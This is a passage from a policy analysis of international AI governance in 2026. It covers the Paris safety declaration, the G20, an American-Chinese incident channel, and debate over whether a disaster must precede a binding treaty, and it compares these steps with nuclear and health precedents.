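On 9 November a smaller group met in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, ten companies and four civil society organisations. All the governments except France's had already signed the September call. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, but not Google or Meta.

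The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including loss of control. They will publish their evaluation results in a standard format, except for sensitive findings, and create a public repository of testing tools. Companies are to comply strictly with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, and to be assessed by independent evaluators.

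The declaration has more detail than the September call and includes companies that build frontier systems. But it is a political promise, and a company that broke it would mainly damage its own reputation. The promise to obey national standards also means little in a country that has few. The declaration's best precedent may be the IAEA's voluntary guidelines on nuclear accidents, which mattered mainly as groundwork for the Chernobyl conventions.

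The G20 has done less. In September its technology ministers met in North Carolina and adopted a consensus statement on AI, research, intellectual property, training and supply chains (*G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology*, 2026). A White House official said the United States would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). The same countries were much quicker to create the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 crisis. G20 leaders will meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December (Ceballos, 2026, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*), and Trump and Xi expect to meet again there.

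| Step | Closest precedent | Is it binding? | Who verifies it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | The climate panel (IPCC) and UN conferences | No | Nobody, since they only assess and discuss |
| September call for an institution | Eisenhower's 1953 proposal for the IAEA | No | Nobody, though the institution could have this role |
| American-Chinese incident channel | The 1963 hotline and the 1971 accidents agreement | A political commitment without published rules | Nobody |
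| Paris declaration | IAEA guidelines before Chernobyl | No | Independent evaluators, if the signatories keep their promise |
| Understanding on military AI | The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons | No | Nobody |
| Incident reporting under the EU's AI Act | The Chernobyl notification convention | Yes, for companies within its scope | The AI Office, which depends heavily on company reports |

### Whether governments need a disaster first

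The only binding rule in the table predates the incidents, which were small and seem to have led only to small agreements. This gives some support to people who expect a serious treaty only after a disaster. Stewart argued in 2023 that states act together once they accept that a threat is credible.

The incidents may not have produced even these. Huxiu connects the American-Chinese channel to the cargo ship because CNN published its story on 18 September, negotiators met two days later and the agreement followed within a week. Two days is very little time to set the agenda for such a negotiation, and neither government has linked the two events. But American officials would have known about the aborted boarding since the spring, so it may have influenced them before the public heard of it.

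Others think waiting is a mistake. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warned that human control over AI could become increasingly difficult within years, and asked governments to agree on clear prohibitions by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, they are nowhere near agreement. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) argues against waiting for "another warning shot", which implies that governments have already had warnings in the incidents of 2026. Aguirre asks how many people have to be hurt before governments act, and wants each country to license AI companies and halt recursive self-improvement immediately.

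Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons until 2018, are more hopeful about existing models. Their paper *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) cites nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that people have governed before. These examples show that international rules are possible, but they are weaker evidence that governments will adopt them in time. The strictest nuclear inspections came after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, and the 2005 International Health Regulations came after SARS. The ban on blinding lasers is a better example of acting early, although no country's power depended on these weapons.

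Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, doubts that an AI counterpart to the IAEA is likely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he says a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible to verify, because advanced projects may be secret, AI has so many users, and the same technology serves civilian and military purposes. His argument is persuasive against a general ban on AI, but less so against limits on the largest training runs, which need conspicuous data centres.

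Kozyulin's objection also exposes a problem with relying on a disaster. A frightened government may be more willing to accept inspectors, but the inspectors would still need a way to see what a chip is computing. Pacing the Frontier calls for developing such tools before anyone needs them, which would be useful whether or not a crisis is necessary. There is therefore a stronger case for preparing early than for expecting an early treaty.

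A larger shock could also do harm. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship, the two governments might have spent September arguing about the boarding instead of an AI channel.

### Which order the year followed

A Narrow Path starts by prohibiting superintelligence, and no government has adopted that order. The companies and governments in Paris are closer to the order OpenAI proposed in 2023, because development continues while they work out common standards. The process that led from the September call to the Paris declaration also resembles CIGI's framework convention, because the signatories agreed on broad aims first and left the obligations for later, although neither the call nor the declaration is a treaty.

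American policy prioritises a national lead. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to stay ahead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and the new chip restrictions serve the same aim. This is roughly the first half of Aschenbrenner's plan, but the United States has not offered shared benefits in return for restraint, which is the second half.

The American-Chinese talks seek some stability between the rivals before any limit on development. In Shenzhen the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability". Xinhua applies that phrase to trade and drug enforcement as well as AI, so it does not mean that they have agreed on what would make an AI race stable. The incident channel most resembles the early stages that MIRI suggested, in which officials open secure lines before they negotiate limits. MIRI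 also suggested that each government tell the other before major training runs, which neither has publicly offered to do.
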